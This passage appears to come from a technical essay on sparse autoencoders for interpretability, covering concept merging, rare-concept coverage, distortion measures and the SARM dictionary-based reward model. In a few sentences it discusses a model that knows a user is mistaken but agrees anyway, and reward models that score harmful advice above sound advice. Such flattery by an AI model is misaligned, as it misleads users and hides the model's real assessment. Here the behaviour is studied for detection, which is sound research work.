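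The activations have already been through one lossy compression. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap and interfere, which researchers call superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) describes a standard toy model of this, in which a network compresses many features into a few neurons. Its training weights each feature's error by the feature's importance, which a sparse autoencoder's objective does not do.

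Bereska and colleagues also estimate how many features a layer effectively holds, by taking the exponential of the entropy of the latents' shares of total activity. Four equally active latents count as 4, but if one accounts for 97 per cent of the activity and the others for 1 per cent each, they count as about 1.2. This is a sensible measure of how a network uses its capacity, but a serious consideration that seldom came up would add very little to the count.

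### The shortest description

Counting active latents rewards ever wider dictionaries. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, point out that a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation in the data would need only one active latent at a time. It would also explain nothing, because it is just a lookup table. They propose choosing the autoencoder with the shortest description length, which is the number of bits needed to send the activations at a fixed level of error. A rough upper limit per token is

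description length ≤ L₀ (B + log₂ D)

L₀ is the number of active latents, B is the number of bits used for each strength, and log₂ D is the number of bits needed to say which of the D latents is active. With B = 7, the formula gives these figures for GPT-2 small:

| Code | Active latents | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The 768 numbers themselves | – | – | 5,376 |
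| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the lookup table, apparently because it multiplies B by log₂ D instead of adding them. With that corrected, the autoencoder still has the shortest code, but it is only modestly shorter than the lookup table's, and it captures only 93 per cent of the variance while the other two codes are exact. A better reason to reject the lookup table is that the receiver also needs the dictionary. The autoencoder's dictionary contains about 19 million numbers, which adds little per token when spread over billions of tokens, whereas no dataset could be large enough to justify sending the lookup table's dictionary.

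In practice, Ayonrinde and colleagues replace the upper limit with the entropy of each latent's strengths, so a latent that is nearly always off takes few bits to encode. They train several autoencoders to the same error, round the strengths as coarsely as that error allows, and pick the one with the lowest total entropy.

They also require "independent additivity", which means that the explanation of several active latents together should be the sum of their separate explanations. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, so nobody could check how every pair interacts. The decoder meets this requirement for the vectors themselves, because it only adds directions together. The requirement also allows latents to form a tree, where a latent for "bird" can be active only if "animal" is, which shortens the description further.

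Additivity is a stronger assumption for values than for animals. A surgeon's incision and a stabbing may share most of their latents, and consent changes the moral significance of the other latents rather than adding a separate amount of good. A dictionary can represent this with a latent for the combination, but that makes the description longer.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their criterion on images of handwritten digits. Among dictionaries with equal error, the narrowest contained small fragments and dots, the widest contained almost complete digits, and the one with the shortest description contained pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging because most people would also describe a digit by its strokes, and the criterion used no labels. But nobody has repeated the test on anything as abstract as a value.

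Description length also helps to decide when a concept should have its own latent. Suppose a model has one direction for honesty and another for politeness. Half of its replies are both honest and polite, 5 per cent are honest but impolite, 5 per cent are polite but dishonest, and the rest are neither honest nor polite. A dictionary could have one latent for each concept, or one for each of the three combinations in which at least one concept is present. Either dictionary can reconstruct the activations perfectly.

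| How honesty and politeness occur | Dictionary | Active latents per reply | Bits per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually together | Two concepts | 1.10 | 1.99 |
| Usually together | Three combinations | 0.60 | 1.57 |
| Independently, equally often | Two concepts | 1.10 | 1.99 |
| Independently, equally often | Three combinations | 0.80 | 2.50 |

Counting active latents always favours combining concepts into one latent. Description length favours this only when the concepts usually occur together, as many values do. In that case, the shortest code splits honesty between two latents, one for honest and polite replies and one for honest but blunt replies, so a researcher looking for honesty would have to find both.

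### The price of separate concepts

The dictionary of combinations keeps all the information, but a smaller dictionary may not. Mencattini and colleagues study this with a simple generative model, in which each activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present:

x = Σ c_ℓ v_ℓ

Here v_ℓ is the direction of concept ℓ, and c_ℓ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. A latent is "monosemantic" if it points along a single concept and "polysemantic" if it mixes several. For a dictionary of m latents, they define polysemanticity as

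P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − max_ℓ cos²(dᵢ, v_ℓ))

If every latent points along one concept, P is 0. A latent halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5 to the sum.

They then prove that a stricter limit on P can never lower the rate needed for a given distortion, or the distortion achievable at a given rate. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, since a stricter limit only removes dictionaries from consideration. The same would be true of any other requirement, and the theorem allows both the rate and the distortion to stay the same under a stricter limit.

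A second result shows where the cost comes from. If the concepts are perpendicular and every latent represents exactly one of them, then

distortion + rate = average number of concepts present

Each concept present either uses a latent or adds one unit of error. A merged latent can do better, because it accounts for two concepts but counts as only one latent.

Add a third concept, humour, to the example. Suppose that 20 per cent of replies are humorous and neither honest nor polite, which leaves 20 per cent with none of the three. The average number of concepts per reply is 1.3. If the dictionary has room for only two latents, both of which may be active at once, these are some of the options:

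| Latents | Distortion | Rate | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty; politeness | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Honesty; humour | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Honesty with politeness; humour | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Honesty; politeness; humour (needs a third latent) | 0 | 1.30 | 0 |

The merged dictionary has the lowest distortion of any two-latent dictionary and the lowest rate in the table. All of its errors occur in the 10 per cent of replies where honesty and politeness conflict. The merged latent stays off for both a blunt truth and a polite falsehood, so the two get the same code. If latents could vary in strength, the merged one would be active at half strength for both, which would halve the error but still give them the same code.

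The difference between honesty and politeness matters most in those replies. A doctor who has missed a diagnosis can admit it or gently reassure the patient, and the merged code no longer distinguishes the two replies. Strengthening this latent to make a model more honest would also make it more polite.

The merger would be easy to miss in testing, because the description "active when the reply is honest" would be right about this latent for 95 per cent of replies and fail only on blunt truths.

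Merging is worthwhile in this example because conflicts between honesty and politeness are less common than humour, and the objective doesn't weight errors by their stakes. If it weighted an error about a conflict more than twice as heavily as a missed joke, separate latents for honesty and politeness would be better.

Mencattini and colleagues stress that merging depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated. Suppose honesty and politeness each apply to 90 per cent of replies, independently, and humour applies to half. Honesty and politeness then occur together in 81 per cent of replies by chance. If an autoencoder has only two latents for these three concepts, merging honesty and politeness produces a distortion of 0.18, while leaving out humour produces 0.5. Values that almost every reply satisfies are therefore good candidates for merging even if they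 are unrelated.

The paper concludes that merging is mainly a data problem. If examples where honesty and politeness conflict became more common than examples of humour, using separate latents for the two would lower the loss. However, a designer has to know which two considerations to separate before collecting the examples. Better training methods may help with other errors, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports less interference between concepts whose directions overlap.

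The exact results depend on the strong assumptions that concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent, that the autoencoder has no constant terms, and that every latent is a plain sum of concepts. Mencattini and colleagues call this a toy model and don't claim that its formulas hold for real networks, but they found the same trade-off in a simulation with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the concepts cannot all be perpendicular. The example also requires a dictionary with fewer latents than concepts, and nobody knows how many concepts a large language model has.

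### Testing the tests of interpretability

Nobody has a list of a real model's concepts either, so researchers can't calculate P and have to use substitutes. Mencattini and colleagues examined nine of these from SAEBench, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders. They compared pairs of autoencoders in which one had a rate and a distortion at least as low as the other's. They reasoned that if greater purity requires a higher rate or distortion, the autoencoder with the lower rate and distortion should have less pure latents, so a good measure of purity should rank it lower.

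Most of the measures failed. AutoInterp, in which a language model judges how easy the latents are to interpret, did worst. It ranked 89 per cent of the pairs in the wrong order for TopK autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma and 99 per cent for ReLU autoencoders, whereas random scores would get about half wrong. Sparse probing, which checks whether single latents predict known concepts, got 35 per cent wrong for TopK and 71 per cent for ReLU.

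This is weaker evidence against AutoInterp than it looks, because the theorem concerns the purest dictionary possible within a given budget, while the test compares dictionaries that people happened to train. One autoencoder may have fewer active latents, smaller errors and purer concepts than another. Mencattini and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mismatch, not as a measurement of interpretability. Still, a high AutoInterp score gives little assurance that a latent labelled "honesty" excludes politeness.

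### Large directions and important ones

The toy model gives every concept the same length, so squared error weights them equally. In real activations, some directions vary far more than others, and squared error gives those the most weight.

Braun and colleagues found a clear counterexample in GPT-2 small. The direction with the most variance before layer 10 mainly marks the first token of a text. Replacing its value at every later token with a value from another text barely changed the model's predictions, and had less effect than doing the same to any of the next 29 directions. Yet an autoencoder trained on squared error reproduced this direction faithfully and had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed partly away from it. An autoencoder trained largely on the model's output had two latents in the same region.

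A small difference in direction can also change a model's output. In the reward models that Puri and Prakash fine-tuned, a difference of 1° to 1.5° determined whether harmful or sound advice scored higher. Rotating an activation by 1.5° produces a squared error of about 0.07 per cent of its squared length. When an autoencoder is allowed an error of several per cent, its training objective does little to preserve a difference that small.

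Squared error depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If one internal coordinate is multiplied by 10 and the next layer divides it by 10, the model behaves exactly as before, but the squared error in that coordinate counts 100 times as much. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) makes this point more generally and proposes measuring a change in the activations by how much it changes the output.

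A latent's strength still predicts its effect on the output fairly well. In 303 tests on the language model Pythia-410M, Picozzi switched off one latent at a time. The rank correlation between a latent's strength and the resulting change in the output was 0.896. When Picozzi's measure of output sensitivity was used instead of strength, the correlation was 0.997.

Another option is "whitening", which rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) found that whitening raised single latents' accuracy at predicting known concepts from about 76 to 81 per cent, but lowered the share of variance captured by about 4 percentage points. They caution that some of the directions that gain influence may be noise. They converted the reconstructions back to the original scale before computing the error,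 so whitening changed the encoder's input and the effect of the sparsity penalty, but not the distortion measure.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, examined 844 autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 models and found signs that curvature in the activations leaves an error that a wider dictionary can't remove. A sum of a few straight directions fits a curved surface poorly. If a model represents degrees of harm along a curve, several latents might each cover one stretch of it, and none would represent harm as a whole.

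### Judging the code by the model's output

Braun and colleagues consider squared error "the wrong goal" and train autoencoders "end to end" instead. They replace an activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and compare the resulting predictions with the original ones:

minimise E[D_KL between the two predictions of the next token] + β E[sum of the latents' strengths]

This is essentially the information bottleneck's distortion, with the model's own next token as the relevance variable Y. The rest of the model acts as a fixed decoder. The table compares three autoencoders at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The last column shows how much each one raises the model's prediction loss above the original 3.139.

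| Training objective | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and activations in later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on the output produced equally good predictions with 40 per cent as many active latents as training on squared error. More than half of the rate under squared error was therefore apparently used to encode detail that made little difference to the next-token prediction.

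However, the output alone does not determine the dictionary. When Braun and colleagues repeated the output-only training from a different random start, they got quite different latents. The activations in later layers also differed greatly from the original ones, so the model may have been reaching the same predictions through different computations. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since matching behaviour does not determine what produced it. Adding the error in later layers to the objective made the latents stable, but it reintroduced a squared-error term, now applied to those layers.

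Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it helps to explain the model's behaviour on the training distribution, which here was web text. An output-based code for values would therefore keep the considerations that often affect the next token of an ordinary web page. It might discard knowledge that the model has but doesn't act on. For example, if a model represents the fact that a user is mistaken but agrees with the user anyway, and that fact has no effect on the reply, the output objective gives no reason to keep it. Squared error does give a reason, provided the direction representing the fact is large enough. Squared error, supposedly the wrong objective, may therefore be the better one for detecting flattery.

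End-to-end training is also slow, since every step runs the language model as well as the autoencoder. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) got most of the benefit by training on squared error and then adding the output term for only the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20 to 50 per cent of the increase in prediction loss. It usually matched or beat full end-to-end training, but did worse at the lowest rate tested, with 20 active latents.

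Several small corrections gave similar gains, and combining them added little. Karvonen infers that training on squared error already finds meaningful features and leaves one easily corrected source of error. If so, changing the distortion measure may alter the dictionary less than Braun and colleagues' results suggest. The effects on interpretability were mixed. For ReLU autoencoders, single latents predicted known concepts better, but removing latents became less effective at correcting a biased classifier. *ScopeSAE* (2026) tests an even lighter correction that adjusts only the decoder. This can change what each latent contributes to the reconstruction but not which inputs activate it, so the correction could not separate honesty from politeness if one latent activated for both.

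A third kind of distortion measures what other people could still learn from the reconstruction. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two codes can have the same squared error and the same number of active latents but preserve different information. For example, a linear predictor may be able to recover honesty from one reconstruction and politeness from the other. Deshpande therefore refits such predictors to the reconstruction and penalizes changes in what they can recover.

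This reduces the advantage of large directions. In a simplified case where one direction has 100 times the variance of another, omitting the larger one increases squared error 100 times as much as omitting the smaller one. Under Deshpande's measure, with the predictors' own penalty set equal to the smaller variance, the loss is only about 4 times as large. Omitting the larger direction is therefore still worse if the measure treats all prediction tasks equally. To change that, a designer has to give tasks that depend on the smaller direction about four times the weight.

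In a simulation, declaring protected tasks in advance reduced distortion on those tasks by 25 per cent, with no visible loss in overall reconstruction. On GPT-2 small, where all tasks had equal weight, the reduction was about 11 per cent. On average, the model predicted ordinary text no worse than it did with a standard autoencoder, but it did worse on a test of identifying which person in a sentence receives something. In the simulation, the protection extended only to new combinations of the declared tasks. To protect honesty, a designer would have to declare tasks that depend on it, including some in which an honest reply is not polite.

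## Rare concepts and the size of the dictionary

Honesty and politeness come up so often that a large dictionary will almost certainly represent them somehow, even if it merges them. A concept that rarely comes up may get no latent. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how often a concept has to occur before it gets one. They trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

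Many latents in the larger dictionaries were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents.

### How often a concept has to occur

To test for a concept, the researchers gave Claude a phrase that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. They did this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), and searched the training data for each name to estimate its frequency.

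Elements that appeared often in the data almost always had a latent, and elements that appeared rarely did not. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. This frequency was about once in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and once in 12 million for the largest. Templeton and colleagues infer that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The training data would probably have to grow in proportion.

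The count of live latents is slightly biased against rare concepts. A latent that activated only on something occurring once in 100 million tokens would have about a 90 per cent chance of never activating in the sample, and would then count as dead.

In the worked example, danger applied to 0.1 per cent of answers. If answers average 500 tokens and each dangerous one activates the concept once, the concept occurs once in 500,000 tokens. By these standards, that is often enough for even the smallest dictionary, provided that the training text resembles those answers. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, flattery and power-seeking, which people often write about. More specific considerations, such as the fact that two particular medicines are lethal together, are more likely to be missing. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for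 only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary.

A dictionary can represent a concept that has no latent of its own through a combination of other latents. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and a latent for New York state together specify New York City. A rare harm might likewise appear as a combination of common latents. The reconstruction would then preserve it, but a researcher who read the dictionary one entry at a time would not find it.

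All four categories consist of things with one-word names. Nobody has plotted the same curve for values, which are harder to count because a text can be about betrayal without using the word. The autoencoders' training data also closely resembled Claude's, so when a latent is missing, the experiment can't show whether the autoencoder saw the concept too rarely or Claude never represented it distinctly.

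### Why common concepts come first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive this pattern from the training objective. They assume that each latent serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular directions, so the loss from each concept can be added up separately. Let p_i be the share of cases in which concept i is present, n_i the number of latents devoted to it, and L_i(n_i) the loss that remains when it is present. Training a dictionary of N latents then amounts to choosing the n_i that

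minimise Σ p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ n_i = N

In the simplest case, a concept is either present or absent. Without a latent, it adds an error of 1 whenever it is present. With one latent, the reconstruction is perfect and the only loss is the penalty β for an active latent. Further latents don't help. The first latent for concept i therefore reduces the average loss by

p_i (1 − β)

The best use of N latents is to cover the N most frequent concepts. Enlarging the dictionary adds concepts in order of frequency, as Templeton and colleagues observed.

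In Mencattini and colleagues' toy model, as long as no latent merges concepts, leaving out a concept raises the distortion by exactly that concept's frequency. A concept about a threat to life therefore counts the same as an equally frequent one about a spelling preference.

Real concepts also vary in strength, and squared error grows with the square of the strength. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) experiments with synthetic concepts that vary in both frequency and strength. With its numbers, omitting a concept that is active in 2 per cent of cases at strength 1 adds 0.02 × 1² = 0.02 to the average squared error. Omitting one that is active in 20 per cent of cases at strength 0.2 adds 0.008. An SAE can therefore give a latent to a rare concept instead of a common one if the model represents the rare one strongly enough. Omitting a concept that is both rare and faint,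 active in 2 per cent of cases at strength 0.2, adds 0.0008. A model might represent serious matters more strongly than trivial ones, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

### Common concepts that take more than one latent

Many common concepts, such as temperature, dates and colour, vary continuously. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to several dozen. With more latents, each could cover a shorter arc, so the autoencoder could describe each point with less total activity. They call this "tiling". Latents used to tile common concepts are unavailable for rare ones.

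To see how much this matters, suppose that the loss from each concept falls as n^(−η), where a small η means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. Suppose also that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), where a large α means that frequencies drop off quickly. In the best allocation, one more latent must reduce the loss equally wherever it goes, since otherwise moving a latent would help. So

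η p_i n_i^(−(1+η)) is the same for every concept, which gives n_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+η))

If η is larger than α, the number of concepts with a latent grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If η is smaller than α, the most common concepts take up a fixed share of the latents at every dictionary size, and the number of concepts with a latent grows only as N^((1+η)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and η = 0.05, a dictionary 100 times as large covers only about 25 times as many concepts.

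A single continuous concept can cause this. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common concept continuous and all the others either present or absent, with α = 0.5. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts, because the other 97 million latents all represented the continuous one.

An η of 0.05 is enough to produce roughly this result. If the most common concept has a frequency of 1, its 97-millionth latent reduces the loss by 0.05 × 97,000,000^(−1.05), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A first latent for the three-millionth concept reduces it by 3,000,000^(−1.5), which is also about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Beyond that point, dividing the continuous concept more finely reduces the loss more than covering a new concept does.

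### Does this happen in real dictionaries?

Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because nobody knows α or η for a real model. They estimated α from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models. When they sorted the latents by how often each one activates, the frequencies fell off with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. However, in their own formula the exponent is 1 + α, which would make α negative and put these autoencoders in the harmless regime. They also warn that the frequencies of latents may not match those of the underlying concepts.

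They measured an η of about 0.05 on hollow spheres, where a concept always has the same strength and only its direction varies. Their best evidence against the problem is that when they let the strength vary too, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. A continuous concept would then take a handful of latents instead of millions.

If many latents tiled one concept, each would point in nearly the same direction as its neighbours. The researchers found only a few dozen such latents in a Gemma Scope autoencoder, and their nearest neighbours were all dead. An autoencoder trained on an image model had many more near-duplicates, although some may just be redundant copies.

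*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as days of the week, colours and years. Reconstructing one of these concepts well took considerably more latents than the concept has dimensions. For years, some latents carried information about the decade, while others responded to the final digit and so activated once every ten years. Real dictionaries therefore do use extra latents for continuous concepts. Bhalla and colleagues did not measure how the number of latents per concept grows with dictionary size, so their results don't show whether it would ever reach millions.

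### One latent for every concept

Even a dictionary with enough latents for every concept can miss the rare ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts and trained autoencoders of four designs, each with 3,200 latents. The most common concepts occurred about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four designs captured about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the concepts, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. In every design, almost all the recovered concepts were among the most frequent.

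A dictionary can miss many concepts and still score well because some concepts occur far more often than others. In this experiment, the most common 8 per cent of concepts account for about 55 per cent of all activity, and the rarest half account for about 0.7 per cent, so an autoencoder could miss 1,600 concepts with hardly any effect on its average error.

When Korznikov and colleagues made all the concepts equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, but the three weaker designs still recovered almost nothing. Uneven frequencies seem to be the main obstacle for TopK at least, though they don't fully explain the weaker designs' failures.

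A theorem in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) appears to suggest the opposite. It shows that if concepts are extremely rare and there are enough latents, the best possible autoencoder recovers every concept. But the theorem assumes that all concepts are equally rare, so no common ones compete with them. It also describes the best solution, which training may not reach.

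One reason is that an autoencoder learns a latent's direction only from the cases in which the latent is active. For example, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), researchers looked for a latent that matched each labelled attribute in photographs of birds. Very few of the birds had purple underparts, and none of the four images that the researchers retrieved with the matching latent showed them.

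*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* calculates how much more slowly autoencoders learn rare concepts. With ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a latent is proportional to how often it is active, so a concept 1,000 times rarer takes about 1,000 times as long to learn. Adam, the optimiser that many autoencoders use, can reduce this to a factor of about 32 in an idealised case. The paper's method, BeFOND, divides each update by an estimate of the latent's frequency, which in theory removes the difference. In a simulation with 16,384 concepts and as many latents, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of the concepts better than any of the alternatives.

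This is one of the more promising fixes because nobody has to name the rare concepts beforehand. However, it needs enough latents for all the concepts, and it takes more computation because it computes each code iteratively. It also speeds up learning equally for every rare pattern, including trivial ones.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) instead divides the latents into groups and gives each group a target frequency. Training adjusts each latent's threshold until the latent activates about that often, which reserves some latents for rare concepts. The designer has to choose the range of frequencies but not the concepts. The paper gives "marmoset" as an example of a rare concept, and a latent in the rarest group could as easily learn to detect marmosets as lethal drug interactions.

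### Training on more of the rare cases

A designer who knows roughly what subject the rare concepts come from can collect more examples of them. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) do this in *Decoding Dark Matter* to train specialised sparse autoencoders. They start with a few seed examples from a subject, retrieve similar passages from a large collection of web text, and continue training a general-purpose autoencoder on those passages. The subject's rare concepts occur much more often in these passages, so a latent for one of them reduces the training loss more.

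For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of research papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens. Retrieving passages with similar embeddings worked better than matching keywords, especially when they tested the autoencoder on physics text in a different format. The specialised autoencoder's latents covered a much larger share of the rare words in physics papers than the latents of an autoencoder that continued training on general text.

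Their best-known result comes from a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers switched off the latents that contributed most to this reliance, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The table gives its lowest accuracy among the four groups, which was 24.4 per cent before any changes.

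| Dictionary | General-purpose | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| Full size (32,768 latents) | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full size, classifier then retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| Cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| Cut to 4,096 latents, classifier then retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

The 12.5 percentage point gain that the paper highlights is in the first row and required only five seed biographies. Retraining the classifier reduced the gain to half a point, so specialisation mattered much more when the dictionary was small.

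Gender is a common concept, though, even in general web text, so this experiment doesn't show that the method finds rare ones. The researchers also used labelled biographies to decide which latents to switch off, and someone looking for an unfamiliar bias would not have those labels.

Other researchers have found similar benefits from specialising. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained on clinical text made smaller errors on such text than Gemma Scope's general-purpose ones. The general-purpose autoencoders' errors also contained more structure that extra latents could have represented. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) trains a second autoencoder to predict the original's errors on a chosen subject, then adds the two outputs to get the final reconstruction. The original autoencoder doesn't change, so its latents keep their meanings.

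All of these methods require somebody to choose the subject. A team worried about suicide could supply seed messages, and retrieval might then find kinds of message the team had not thought of. But nobody will supply seeds for a consideration that nobody suspects. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that unrepresentative seeds can lead an autoencoder to miss relevant concepts.

### Giving large errors more weight

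Specialised data has common and rare concepts of its own, and training on the average loss still favours the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to examples with large errors. If L_i is the ordinary loss on example i, including the sparsity penalty, the tilted loss over a batch of N examples is

(1/t) ln[(1/N) Σ e^(t L_i)]

When t is close to 0, this is the ordinary average. As t increases, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the last column gives the share of the weight in the next training update that goes to the example with the higher loss.

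| t | Tilted loss | Weight on the example with a loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.43 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.93 | more than 99.99% |

A large t can also overcome rarity. If one example in a batch of 1,000 has a loss of 3 and the rest have a loss of 1, the high-loss example gets 0.1 per cent of the weight under the ordinary average. It gets 0.7 per cent at t = 1 and nearly all the weight at t = 10.

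In a test on a very small language model, a tilted loss with t = 10⁹ reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. In the physics experiment, adding a tilt let the latents cover more of the rare words but also made them broader. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which a tilted autoencoder is better at detecting that something rare is present and an ordinary one gives finer control over particular concepts. The gain in the biography experiment came from the ordinary, untilted loss.

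The tilted loss doesn't require anyone to name the rare concepts, but it works only if important examples have large errors. Suppose one example in the table is a message with a faint hint of suicidal intent, with a loss of 1, and the other is a passage of obscure computer code, with a loss of 3. At t = 1, the tilt cuts the weight on the message from 50 to 12 per cent.

An autoencoder could easily lose a message's hint of a rare value and still have a low reconstruction error. Most of the activation for such a message represents ordinary things like its grammar, topic and tone, which common latents reconstruct well, and the hint might account for only 1 per cent of the activation's squared length. A loss that mainly penalises large errors will therefore do little to correct the omission.

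### Weighting the parts of an activation

Cui and colleagues also change the weights in the loss, but they weight the coordinates of each activation instead of the examples. Their aim is to deal with interference. Suppose that two concepts share a coordinate but point in opposite directions, with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. They nearly cancel, leaving 0.2 in the activation, and in a standard autoencoder one latent reports 0.2 and the other 0. Cui and colleagues therefore give less weight to coordinates that mix several concepts:

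minimise E[Σ γ_j² (x_j − x̂_j)²]

Here x_j is one coordinate of the activation, x̂_j is its reconstruction, and γ_j is its weight. Nobody can directly observe how many concepts a coordinate mixes, so the method uses variance as a guide and gives larger weights to coordinates that vary more. On the language model Pythia-160M, this weighting raised the score for how accurately written descriptions predict a latent's activity by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

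This weighting could make matters worse for a rare value. If one coordinate represents only danger and equals 1 in 0.1 per cent of cases, and another represents only sourcing and equals 1 in 10 per cent, their variances are about 0.001 and 0.09. When γ_j equals the variance, as in the setting with the largest gains, an error in the sourcing coordinate counts about 8,000 times as much as an error of the same size in the danger coordinate, and sourcing is also relevant 100 times as often. Real coordinates mix many concepts, so the effect would be less extreme, but the coordinates that vary most still get the largest weights.

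None of these losses accounts for how much is at stake in each example. Even if a designer weighted examples by their stakes, the weight would apply to the whole activation, so the autoencoder could reduce its loss by reconstructing the grammar of a suicidal message more accurately and still leave out the intent. To give extra weight to the intent itself, the designer would already have to know which direction represents it, which is what the autoencoder was trained to find.

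## Selecting value features from a sparse dictionary

Even if a dictionary contains a latent for suicidal intent, someone has to find it among tens of thousands of others. Researchers usually first compress activations or text without labels, then use preference labels to pick out the latents that matter. An early example is *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, which looked for the latents that most raised or lowered a reward model's score.

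### Compressing first and choosing afterwards

Let x be an activation, z the strengths of all its latents, and Y the preference label. The second stage looks for a small set S of latents that predicts the labels well. An idealised version is to

maximise I(z_S;Y), with at most k latents in S

Researchers use simpler scores in practice, but the same limit applies to all of them:

I(z_S;Y) ≤ I(z;Y) ≤ I(x;Y)

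Labels can only select from the distinctions the dictionary learned in the first stage. If honesty and politeness share a latent, no number of honesty labels will separate them, and if a rare concept has no latent, there may be no feature for the labels to select.

The compression is compatible with any choice of Y. If the labels recorded which response used British spelling, the same procedure would return latents for spelling. Reversing every preference label would leave the selected latents the same but flip their signs. The labels therefore determine which latents in the dictionary count as relevant to values and whether they count for or against a response.

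### SARM, a reward model built on a dictionary

In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla trained autoencoders to see which features survived a reward model's bottleneck. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead made one part of the reward model, which they call SARM. They built it in four steps:

1. They ran about a billion tokens of web text through a Llama 3 model and recorded the activations halfway up the network. They kept only the last token of each sentence, hoping to capture the meaning of the sentence instead of individual words.
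2. They trained a TopK autoencoder on these activations. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the dictionary has 65,536 latents, of which 192 can be active at once.
3. They removed the upper half of the language model, attached the autoencoder's encoder in its place, and gave each latent a weight w_i.
4. They froze the encoder and trained the weights on a collection of 80,000 preference pairs, using the standard reward-model objective. The remaining layers of the language model continued to learn during this step.

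The score of a response is a weighted sum of the latents active on its last token:

r = Σ z_i w_i

GPT-4o then wrote a description of each latent from the texts that activated it. The table lists some of these latents, each with one text that activated it.

| Description | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) | Example of an activating text |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 | The answer to a chemistry problem |
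| General advice | +7.6 | A comparison of two science books |
| Ethical considerations | +7.1 | An offer to answer further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.3 | A joke about nationalities in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 | Advice to delete the evidence of a theft |
| Risk-taking and consequences | −8.9 | A reminder that stealing is risky |

The autoencoder was not given labels for ethics or crime, yet the signs on these latents are what most people would hope for. One can learn much less from an ordinary reward model's score. However, the latents' descriptions are loose. The "ethical considerations" latent, for example, responds to a stock closing line, so a response could earn some of its reward for ethics by ending politely.

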